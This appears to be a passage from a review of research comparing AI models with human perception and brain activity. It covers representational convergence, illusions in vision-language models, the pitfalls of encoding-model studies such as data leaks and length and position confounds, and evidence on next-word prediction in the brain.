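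Other measures compare all the distances between items at once, and their chance level is harder to predict. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level rises with the number of values a model uses to represent each item. It also rises with the number of layers, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Larger models could therefore appear to converge even if they didn't.

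The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their photographs, repeat the whole comparison many times, and set a threshold τ that unrelated pairs seldom exceed. A score s above the threshold becomes

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and anything below it counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.55 shrinks to 0.25. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the measures that use all the distances. Models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

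Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study used only 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, a beagle's nearest neighbours may just be other dogs. In a much larger one, they could be beagles in the same pose, and the two models may not choose the same ones. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement falls sharply as the collection grows unless the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion, to nearly 10,000 for a collection of a million. Neither better language models nor richer captions produced agreement on fine detail.

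*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) compared people's similarity judgements of scenes with their judgements of captions. The two sets of judgements had much in common, but the scene judgements matched an image-processing network more closely than a language model's representations, probably because the captions left out visual detail.

Three other papers question how to interpret the evidence for convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the corrected measures differ in both scale and what they compare, since the neighbour score ignores distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on the criterion for a match and on how the models were trained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying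 reality from similar representations. The objection is fair, and captions offer a simpler explanation for the similarity. People who write captions can see, so a model trained on their words learns some of the ways they group what they see.

### Seeing an illusion and recognising one

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that point outwards. People still see the difference after measuring the lines. Models that accept images can answer questions about such figures, but their training text also describes the famous ones, so a correct or human-like answer may come from that text rather than the image.

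Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, for example by making one line visibly longer. GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the originals, where it typically had to say that the two parts were the same, but on only 4.45% of the altered versions. The researchers then removed the parts of each figure that cause the illusion. On these controls, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.55% to 52.24% when the answer changed. The ratio of the two drops is

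(91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

Memory of the famous figures probably explains much of the difference, but the large drop on the controls suggests that GPT-5 also had trouble detecting the change. By contrast, the ratio was below 1 for every Qwen model, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weak visual processing.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) separated how a picture looks from what is in it. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions. Some reversed the misleading parts, so that the illusion should favour the opposite answer, and others left those parts out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about the images with and without reasoning first.

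When asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer. When asked which line looked longer, it did give illusory answers, even after the prompt stated that the lines were equal. To rule out a habit of answering "top", Watanabe took the answers that named a side and calculated the share that matched the illusion. A model that always answers "top" would score 50%, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other side. After being told the lines were equal, Sonnet with reasoning scored 85% on average and 100% on the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without reasoning scored close to chance.

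Other answers came from recognising a familiar illusion. The Kanizsa figure makes people see a triangle that isn't drawn, and the models usually reported one even when the surrounding shapes faced the wrong way to produce it. The Ouchi pattern normally seems to move, and the models also reported motion in a version that doesn't have this effect. For the "rotating snakes", Sonnet with reasoning reported motion in the control image too, but in the real illusions it nearly always named the direction people would see.

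Watanabe concludes that many answers depend on the picture, but that the models may have learned how people describe such pictures. A model could detect which line has outward fins and call it longer because it has learned that people see it that way. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) likewise notes that a machine could understand how an illusion looks to people without being susceptible to it.

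A stronger test would add the arrowheads and fins to lines that differ in length. People see the two lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads is longer. If a model's judgements of length shifted in the same way, it would be less likely that the model was relying on a remembered description of the illusion. Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to predict video reproduced illusory motion, so illusions can arise without any such description.

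### Relations between sensations and the process of perceiving

Similarity ratings can stay the same even if the sensations behind them change. In an old thought experiment, someone sees every colour as a different one, but all the similarities between colours are preserved, so that person's ratings would match everyone else's. A model's matching ratings therefore show that it has recovered relations between sensations, but not that it has sensations or arrives at its ratings through anything like seeing or hearing.

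Changing a system's input reveals more about its processing than describing the change to it. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) used a test in which people arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue, and colour-blind people make characteristic mistakes. Models told that they were colour-blind mostly recited part of a textbook answer. When the researchers instead changed the colours in the images to imitate colour-blind vision, without telling the models, the models produced the characteristic pattern of mistakes in 54 to 59 of 60 trials. Their answers therefore depended on the colours in the image, and a description of colour blindness did not have the same effect. People with normal vision would probably also find it hard to pretend to be colour-blind on this test.

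Conflicts between sources of information test the process more directly. Suppose sight puts the width of a block at 50 mm, with a typical error of 1 mm, and touch puts it at 55 mm, with a typical error of 2 mm. The best estimate weights each source by 1 divided by its squared error:

(50 × 1 + 55 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 51 mm

When the brain combines information from different senses, it weights each sense roughly according to its reliability. Xie and Alanwar gave six models conflicting images and text. The models generally gave more weight to the more reliable source, but they adjusted those weights by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount, and many answers copied the text. Similarity ratings could not have revealed this because they do not measure how a judgement changes when one source becomes less reliable.

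## How well model activity predicts brain recordings

Brain recordings let researchers compare people and models as they process language, whereas ratings and answers record only the outcome. The usual method is an encoding model, a regression that predicts the brain's response to a stretch of text from a language model's internal activity on the same words. Some encoding models have scored close to the highest possible, but neuroscientists disagree about how much of this success has to do with language.

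### How an encoding study works

People read or listen to a text while a machine records their brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of brain cells. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and may take two seconds to make each image, long enough for a speaker to say several words. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed directly on the brain and is much faster, but only patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, usually epilepsy, can take part. Many studies look only at the language network, the mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond selectively to language. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing responses to sentences and to strings of nonwords.

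The language model then processes the same text. Many of these studies use GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Each layer represents a token as 1,600 numbers, and researchers usually test one layer at a time. If a single brain image covers a whole sentence, they add or average the numbers for all its tokens, or keep only those for the last token.

For each voxel or electrode, they fit a linear regression:

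predicted response = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is one of the model's numbers and wⱼ is the regression's weight for it. With 1,600 weights and only a few hundred sentences, an ordinary regression can match the training data perfectly, noise included, and then predict new sentences badly. Most studies therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (observed response − predicted response)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

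The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. If the input is a single number x, and both x and the response y average zero, the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 8 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.4 when λ is 10. Researchers pick the λ that works best on data set aside for this purpose.

Finally, they use the regression to predict responses to text it was not fitted on, and correlate these predictions with the recorded responses. They repeat this with different parts of the text held out, then combine the results across recording sites and people. The language model stays fixed throughout.

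### The noise ceiling

No model could predict a brain recording perfectly, because head movements, wandering thoughts and the equipment all add noise. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score given this noise. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, estimated it by predicting one participant's responses from the other participants' responses and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. They then divided each model's correlation by the ceiling.

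Suppose an encoding model's predictions have a correlation of 0.30 with the recordings, and the ceiling is 0.32. The normalised score is

0.30 / 0.32 = 94%

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so the same model accounts for 0.30² = 9% of the variance in the recordings. Both figures are correct. A ceiling of 0.32 means that even recordings from other people's brains would predict only about 10% of the variance.

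Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling correlation also makes a weak fit look stronger than dividing the variances would. Schrimpf and colleagues report a score of 32% for one set of recordings with a ceiling of 0.20. The raw correlation was therefore about 0.064, so the model explained about 0.4% of the variance, a tenth of the 4% that the ceiling allows. A ceiling estimated from other people also leaves out any response that is consistent in one person but unlike everyone else's, so a model can score 100% and still leave some consistent responses unexplained.

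### The main results

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three existing sets of recordings from the brain's language network. The table gives the normalised scores of GPT-2 XL, the best model overall.

| Recordings | People | Text | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| ECoG, reading | 5 | 52 separate sentences of eight words | 0.17 | close to 100% |
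| fMRI, listening | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

Earlier models had typically reached at most 30 to 50%. Static word vectors such as GloVe, which give a word the same list of numbers in every context, did poorly. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to score higher, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. More surprisingly, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51% before training, when its weights were still random.

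Other teams have since obtained good predictions from larger samples and different material. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) analysed the responses of 102 people to 400 separate sentences, using fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) found that a model's representations of words in context predicted ECoG recordings better than static vectors did. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports significant predictions for people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The review *Linguistics and human brain* criticises the field for mostly having participants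 just read or listen. As an exception, Ariel Goldstein and a different group of colleagues (2025) applied encoding models to everyday conversations, combining representations of sound, speech and language.

Larger models generally fit the recordings better. In one experiment, ten epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers analysed recordings from 160 electrodes in eight of them. They tested four families of models, with 82 million to 70 billion weights. Each doubling in size improved the fit by roughly the same amount up to about 7 billion weights, after which the fit levelled off. Larger models also represent each token with more numbers, which gives the regression more predictors. When the researchers reduced every model's token representations to the same number of values, larger models still generally fit better, but all the fits were considerably worse.

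Oh and Schuler found the opposite for reading times, which larger models predicted less accurately. Their measure, surprisal, depends only on the model's final probabilities. An encoding model instead uses hundreds or thousands of values from inside the network, and its regression can give little weight to those that don't help predict the brain's response.

The amount and kind of training seem to matter too. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), Ren, Jin and colleagues compared 23 models with fMRI recordings by checking whether pairs of texts that produced similar activity in a model also did so in the brain. The match improved with model size, the amount of pretraining text and post-training. But enormous amounts of text may not be necessary. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on about as much language as a child hears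 already predicted the passage recordings well.

### Leaks between neighbouring moments

A test on held-out text is fair only if the training data don't give away the answers. Schrimpf and colleagues held out a random fifth of the data at a time, so one sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the sentences before and after it were in the training set. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), showed how much this matters.

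Brain responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be similar for reasons that may be unrelated to the words. Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage are 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 because the participant is becoming more alert. A program given the responses to the first and third sentences can correctly predict 2.2 for the second by averaging them, without any information about the second sentence's content.

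The same team wrote both papers and built a regression on this principle. It gives each sentence a code that resembles those of neighbouring sentences but shares nothing with those of other passages. With random splits, the regression roughly matched or outperformed GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. In the analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in the passage recordings, over 50% in the ECoG recordings and nearly all of it in the story recordings. Some of this overlap could still come from language, because neighbouring sentences are usually about the same topic.

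Holding out whole passages or stories avoids this problem. The neighbour codes then necessarily score zero, and GPT-2 XL's fit shrinks. In the analysis by Feghhi and colleagues, GPT-2 XL still accounted for 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two passage experiments. Those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.18 and 0.19, or 55 to 60% of the ceiling Schrimpf and colleagues reported, compared with close to 100% in the original result. The conversion is rough because the teams averaged their results differently. For the stories, GPT-2 XL no longer predicted any brain region significantly better than a constant did.

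Random splits also changed which layers of a model looked most like the brain. For the passages, GPT-2 XL's first and last layers scored best with random splits, but its middle layers scored best when the researchers held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86), so random splits could reverse conclusions about which layers most resemble the brain.

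The same problem affects the finding about child-sized training, because Hosseini and colleagues also used random splits. With random splits, a regression with no language training can score about as well as a fully trained GPT-2 XL, so a high score does not show that a child-sized amount of text is enough. The finding may still be right, but it needs to be tested with whole passages held out.

How researchers combine a model's activity across tokens can also bias a comparison. Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT-style models fitted brain recordings better than BERT-style models, which also use the text after each token. For each sentence in the passages, they used only the activity at the last token, which was always a full stop. This choice gave the GPT-style model a significant advantage in 51% of the pairings that Hadidi and colleagues tested, even with whole passages held out. When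 they summed or averaged the activity across tokens instead, the figure was below 10%.

### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Holding out whole passages does not remove every simple explanation. Longer sentences may produce stronger responses, and the opening sentence of each passage may produce a different response from the last. GPT-2 XL's activity contains information about both. To find out how much of its fit they explain, researchers run one regression on the simple features, one on the model's activity and one on both together:

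share accounted for = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(simple features)] / R²(model)

R² is the proportion of variance that a regression explains in held-out data. In the first passage experiment, Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position explained 1.47% of the variance, GPT-2 XL explained 3.15% and the two together explained 3.40%. The share is therefore

1 − (3.40 − 1.47) / 3.15 = 39%

This control did not account for the other 61% of GPT-2 XL's fit. Feghhi and colleagues then added more features one at a time, and the table shows how much of the fit remained after each step.

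| Features in the regression | GPT-2 XL's fit remaining, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 60.9% | 39.3% |
| Plus static word vectors | 18.8% | 9.9% |
| Plus separate vectors for each sense of a word | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 10.1% | 2.2% |

The first row is the most damaging to the original claims, because sentence length has little to do with how a person or a model understands a passage. But if both the brain and GPT-2 XL respond to what words mean, that is a real similarity, even though a fixed list of word vectors can capture it. Feghhi and colleagues derived the vectors for sentence structure from GPT-2 XL, by averaging its activity over 100 sentences with the same structure but different words. The success of these vectors helps identify which of the model's information matters, but doesn't show that the model was unnecessary.

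Hadidi and colleagues extended the test to all three sets of recordings, using position and word rate, which is the number of words in each sentence or brain image. Every measurement in the ECoG recordings covered one word, so they used position alone there, and it accounted for over 80% of GPT-2 XL's fit. For the stories, position and word rate accounted for nearly all of the fit. For the passages, position, word rate and GloVe vectors together accounted for over 85%. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the regions in the story recordings. Three other language models gave similar results.

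These percentages measure overlap, so they cannot show which of two related features the brain responds to. In the ECoG sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, apparently as the reader builds up the meaning. If so, a word's position would predict the recordings well because it increases along with comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that, in the passages, position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what sentence structure explained. The passages are therefore poorly suited to deciding whether the match between models and brains depends on word meaning or on grammar, although researchers have used them for that purpose.

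The small number of improvements is also only weak evidence that GPT-2 XL contributes nothing more. The ECoG recordings come from five people, one of whom had 47 of the 97 electrodes. A regression with 1,600 noisy predictors needs a lot of data to outperform a simple one.

### Untrained models

Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's design was somewhat brain-like before it learned anything, much as evolution may have prepared the human cortex for language. But a model with random weights still contains information about a sentence's length and its position in a passage. GPT-2 adds a different set of numbers to the input at each position, so sentences in the same place in a passage get similar representations even if those numbers are random. Each token's activity also tends to have a positive average after the first layer, so when researchers add up the activity of a sentence's tokens,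 the total grows with the sentence's length.

In the passage experiments, sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the untrained model's fit. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the fit in all three sets of recordings, and that the untrained model did not significantly improve on them at any recording site. These results remove a reason for thinking that GPT-2's design resembles the brain's, though they do not show that the design is unlike it.

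Training can improve how well a language model predicts brain recordings. In the podcast experiment on model size, the smallest member of one family predicted the recordings significantly better after training than before, whichever layer the researchers used. Much of this improvement may come from information about individual words.

### Word length and scrambled models

Models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, including areas that process basic features of speech sounds. In an essay, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva explains that words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model's information about the length of written words helps predict the brain's response to spoken ones. When her team removed word length information from a model's activity, that activity no longer predicted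 responses in the auditory cortex.

This is the clearest example of a model predicting brain recordings for the wrong reason. Toneva says her team noticed it only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. They know much less about the areas that interpret sentences, where a similar coincidence would be harder to spot.

A broader approach compares a language model with scrambled versions of itself. The preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains? Prediction Scores Are Not Enough* (Jia, 2026) did this with recordings from three other collections. A model's activity had to predict the brain recordings better than simple features and better than controls such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. None of the 414 comparisons passed. Jia also required the model to reproduce patterns shared between brains, among other tests, and classed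 all 146 final results as explained by the controls.

The result is not decisive. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons showed a positive correlation with the recordings to begin with, so in most cases there was no fit for the controls to explain. The podcast experiment on model size got clearly positive scores with a similar method, which suggests that Jia's analysis may have been bad at detecting a fit. Jia checked that the procedure could detect artificial signals and patterns shared between brain recordings, but those checks don't show that it could detect a weak relationship between a brain and a language model. The check on shared patterns also succeeded in one collection and failed in another, where recordings of different people listening to a podcast did not reliably predict each other. Jia says the findings apply to the analysed data and not to all language models.

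### The defence of encoding models

In *Open reviews* (2025), Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who uses encoding models himself, reviewed the 2025 preprint of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues. He calls its criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but warns against rejecting the whole method. He checked papers he knew, and most, including those by Caucheteux and King and by Goldstein's group, seemed to have held out continuous stretches of text or entire stories. The counts in the final version of the paper support him. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies with random splits. Seven used the same recordings as Schrimpf and colleagues, and the other was the only one among 28 studies of other recordings.

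Nastase also objects to the recordings. The three datasets come from ten, five and five people, and two of them used separate sentences or short passages, which give a language model little context. He points to studies with about 100 participants, or with five hours of stories per participant, in which models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. The test that locates the language network selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, but an encoding model needs voxels whose response varies from one sentence to another. Simple features may have an unusual advantage in the selected voxels.

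Hadidi and colleagues accept most of this. They list the short texts, small samples and choice of voxels as limitations, and say their conclusions apply to these three sets of recordings. Their preprint's title referred to "illusions of alignment", while the published title refers to spurious alignment that "can emerge" from poor methods. They reply, however, that responses in the language network vary reliably between sentences, so its voxels are of some use for this purpose.

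Nastase's defence is convincing on random splits, which most of the field had avoided, but less complete on the simple features. As he says, many fMRI studies have controlled for word rate since 2016, but Hadidi and colleagues found that few had controlled for position. Richard Antonello and colleagues found that position also affects recordings from long stories. They detected a signal tied to it in the first 100 seconds and left that period out of their tests.

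Other evidence suggests that the fit is real but may not reveal much about how the brain processes language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between models and fMRI recordings persist with other measures of similarity and when the representations are reduced to fewer dimensions. The correlations also appear only with models trained on human language. If position alone explained them, they should also appear with models trained on something else, since those models could represent position too. The study of Mandarin, English and French found the fit robust across languages and model designs. One explanation it considers is that models and brains represent word meanings in similar ways, rather than sharing computations. This would be consistent with the large contribution of static vectors in the passage experiments.

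In the podcast recordings, language models predicted brain activity markedly better than static vectors or speech features did separately. To find out how much of that advantage comes from processing words in context, researchers would have to combine static vectors, speech features and position in one regression and measure how much adding the language model improves the predictions.

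## Whether the brain predicts the next word as models do

Schrimpf and colleagues took GPT-2 XL's fit to brain recordings as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. This conclusion combines two claims. The first is that the brain uses what a person has already heard to form expectations about what comes next. The second is that the brain's language system has the same objective as a model in pretraining, which is to predict the next word as accurately as possible. The first could be true without the second. A listener might anticipate words only in order to work out what the speaker means, just as a chess player tries to anticipate the opponent's next move only in order to win.

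### Responses to unexpected words

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, shows a response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Less expected words produce a stronger response. In an example from El Periódico Mediterráneo's *El cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial predicen el lenguaje* (2026), someone who hears "the coffee was too hot to drink in one ..." expects "sip", and "spanner" would produce a much larger N400.

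Kölbl and colleagues looked for this effect in ordinary listening in a 2026 study. They recorded EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG) from 29 people listening to about 50 minutes of a science-fiction audiobook in German. Three language models, a BERT model and two Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, scored how predictable each noun was. More predictable nouns produced smaller N400s, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles* (2026). BERT normally uses the text on both sides of a word, so its scores, unlike those of the Llama models, may partly reflect words that the listeners had not yet heard.

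Predictability affects the brain's response to language at several levels, such as speech sounds, words and meanings. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) cite many studies that found such effects in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, including one from 2022 by their co-author Micha Heilbron and others. *Neural recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* reports similar effects in advanced learners of English, none of whom had learned it before age five. Their MEG responses to an audiobook differed little from those of native speakers.

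These responses come after the word has begun, so, like long reading times, they may reflect the difficulty of fitting the word into the sentence rather than a failed prediction. Schönmann and colleagues point out that Hale first proposed surprisal as a measure of that difficulty. The study of English learners also found effects of entropy, the uncertainty before the next sound or word arrives, and these are harder to explain this way. Conversation also suggests that people anticipate what comes next. They often reply with no gap after the other person stops, which they could hardly do without some idea of how the sentence would end.

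### Signs of a word before it begins

Researchers can observe a prediction directly only if they find it in the brain before the word arrives. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which EEG patterns just before a highly predictable noun revealed whether it referred to something animate. However, participants waited one second for the noun, which may have encouraged them to guess in a way that normal listening does not.

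Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words in natural speech. They recorded brain activity from 1,330 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. For each moment from two seconds before a word's onset to two seconds after, they fitted a separate encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the word's vector. If the vector predicted activity one second before the word began, the brain might already have been preparing for it.

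The vectors predicted brain activity better than chance as early as two seconds before a word began, and more accurately for predictable words than for unpredictable ones. Neural networks could also identify upcoming words to some extent from this earlier activity. Many researchers took these results as the most direct evidence yet that brains predict the next word. But two seconds is about eight words at normal speaking speed, and few listeners could guess a word that far in advance.

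### How neighbouring words imitate a prediction

A simpler explanation is that neighbouring words are related. "Tree" often follows "pine", and a verb ending in "-s" often follows "he" or "she". Because the word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", a regression that receives the vector for "Holmes" can predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" even if the listener did not expect "Holmes".

Suppose some feature of the current word has a correlation r with brain activity, and the same feature of the next word has a correlation ρ with that of the current word. If the next word is related to the activity only through the current word, then

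correlation of the next word with current activity = ρ × r

With r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, this correlation is 0.06, well above the 0.003 or so that chance would typically produce in a recording of 85,719 words. Predictable words are more closely related to the words before them, so their ρ is higher. If it is 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.10. Both results that Goldstein, Zada and colleagues reported can therefore arise in a brain that responds only to the word it is hearing.

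Schönmann and colleagues tested whether this happens with real speech. They first repeated the analysis on MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They counted a word as predictable if it was GPT-2 XL's top prediction, as about 36% of the words were. They found both results again. In the periods before word onset when the vectors predicted brain activity significantly better for predictable words, the advantage was 17%, 25% and 46% in the three listeners.

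The team then replaced the brain recordings with representations of the story that can't predict anything. The first control used the vector of the word the listener was hearing at each moment. The second used the sound's overall loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. Upcoming words predicted both the earlier vectors and the earlier sound, and did so better when those words were predictable. This worked even when the team gave each word a vector of random numbers, because a regression can learn which words tend to occur together. The controls produced the same pattern with the podcast that Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had used.

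A sound recording may reflect the narrator's knowledge of the next word, since people pronounce a word slightly differently depending on what follows. This would give the regression another way to succeed without any prediction by the listener. The first control avoids this complication because it uses only the words.

A second set of MEG recordings supports the simpler explanation. In these, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech designed to reduce each word's influence on the sound of its neighbours. Predictable words no longer had a reliable advantage before onset, either in the brain recordings or in the sound. Having only about a tenth as much data per person could also explain the change in the brain results, but it would not so easily explain the same change in the sound.

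Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had anticipated the problem and tried to correct for it. One correction removes every pair of words that occurs more than once, and another subtracts from each word's vector whatever the previous word's vector can predict. Schönmann and colleagues found that after the subtraction, the vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors but could still predict the earlier sound. The sound of "Sherlock" includes details that its vector doesn't capture in a simple way, and what remains of the vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word. The regression can therefore still link "Holmes" to those details, and the same would apply to brain activity.

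In *Language Models* (2026), a commentary on the paper, Antonello calls this route to apparent prediction a "mirage". He agrees with Schönmann and colleagues that it doesn't rule out prediction in the brain. A regression may succeed because of relations between words that either the brain or the regression could have used. Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the controls as a benchmark, so that brain activity would count as evidence of prediction only if upcoming words predicted it better than they predict the stimulus. Their MEG recordings did not pass this test, though less noisy recordings from electrodes on the brain might.

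Kölbl and colleagues also found more activity in left frontal and temporal areas before predictable nouns began. The same caution applies to this finding, because predictable nouns tend to follow different words from unpredictable ones, and activity just before the noun could differ for that reason. Patrick Krauss, a member of the team, nevertheless says the study "allowed us to prove that the brain actively predicts language". His colleague Achim Schilling says that similar results do not automatically mean that brains and models work in the same way.

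### Whether the brain prepares a word's own pattern

If a listener prepares for a word by activating the pattern that normally represents it, the pattern should look similar before and after the word begins. Azizpour and colleagues tested this on the Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings. They fitted an encoding model to activity 300 milliseconds after word onset, when the fit was best, and used it to predict activity at other times. Before onset, it worked for no more than about 400 milliseconds. Most of the signal before onset therefore can't be the word's normal pattern activated early.

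They then removed everything from the earlier activity that later activity could predict. The short overlap disappeared, but most of the earlier signal remained, which confirms that the two are largely separate. The overlap could still have been either real preparation or a false sign of it, since the procedure would have removed both.

An eLife reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that a brain could represent a prediction differently from the word itself, perhaps as a range of possible meanings. The activity in these recordings also kept changing after the word began, so a prediction would have no single pattern to match. Azizpour and colleagues accept that this test excludes only one form of prediction, but reply that they also ran another test.

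In the other test, they added the next word's vector to the current word's. If the brain held information about the next word in any form that linear regression could detect, this should have improved the fit as the current word began. The fit improved only about 250 milliseconds later, when the listener was usually already hearing the next word. Adding the previous word's vector improved the fit immediately. The results were similar with static vectors, which matters because GPT-2's vector for the current word already contains information about GPT-2's prediction of the next word.

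We would expect this if the simpler explanation were right. The next word's vector can predict current activity when used alone, because it carries information about the current word, but it adds nothing once the regression includes the current word. But in 2023, Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues found that adding future words did improve the fit to fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They averaged the vectors over 1.5 seconds, long enough for several words. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the fMRI result may reflect expectations about the general meaning of what follows.

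Their own negative result is provisional. The reviewers noted that the study was missing significance tests, gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, and excluded words made up of several tokens, which tend to be rarer and more meaningful. The researchers have promised to address all these points. Listeners may also anticipate some words strongly and most hardly at all, and an average over thousands of words could hide this.

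### Prediction within phrases

A language model's training loss counts every token's surprisal equally, wherever the token falls in the sentence. In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025) asked whether the brain is equally sensitive to surprisal throughout a sentence. They examined constituents, which are groups of words that form a grammatical unit. In "The young woman bought a car", "woman" continues the constituent that begins with "the", while "bought" starts a new one.

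The team ran three MEG experiments to measure how strongly the brain's response depended on the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning ("cars" contains two). The response to surprisal was significantly stronger within a constituent, such as a phrase, than across a boundary between constituents. The size of the difference also depended on how certain the boundary was. The researchers confirmed the findings with recordings from electrodes on the brains of people listening to English stories.

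The result concerns how much the brain's response rises with each bit of surprisal, not how much surprisal the words carry. Words that start a new phrase are often harder for models to predict too, so a larger average response to those words would not distinguish brains from models. Suppose, as an invented example, that each bit of surprisal adds 5 units to the brain's response inside a constituent but only 3 units after a boundary. A word with 6 bits of surprisal would then add 30 units inside a constituent and 18 after a boundary, even though the model assigns it the same surprisal in both positions.

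ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt where part of the team works, attributes the difference to limited working memory. It proposes that the brain saves effort by predicting carefully only within the unit it is building and accepting less accurate predictions elsewhere. The institute concludes that the brain is not a next-word-prediction machine.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiments. The brain could try to predict every word but do it less well across phrase boundaries because its memory is limited, much as Oh and Linzen suggest for reading. Finishing one phrase and starting another may also require other processing that weakens the measured effect of surprisal. Grammar and predictability are also hard to separate because, as *What's Surprising About Surprisal* notes, surprisal may contain information about phrase structure. The experiments do establish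 that the relationship between a model's surprisal and brain activity is not constant, so the brain's expectations, or its use of them, must differ from the model's.

### Whether better prediction brings a better fit

If brains and models resemble each other because they share the objective of predicting the next word, a model should become more brain-like as it gets better at prediction. Comparisons between fully trained models seemed to support this, but those models also differ in size, design and training text. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, instead followed the same models through training. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points each, from the random starting state to the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens.

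They compared these models with five sets of brain recordings, holding out whole topics or stories for testing. In each model, they selected 128 units using the same kind of test that locates the language network in a person. With the number of predictors fixed this way, larger models did not reliably fit the recordings better, as they had in the podcast experiment on model size.

The fit hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, which is close to what a child has heard by the age of 12. It then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off or declined. The lack of early improvement need not contradict the finding by Hosseini and colleagues on child-sized training, because Pythia's weights change only about once every 2 million tokens and had changed only about 60 times by that point. A model that goes over a small body of text many times would have learned far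 more from it.

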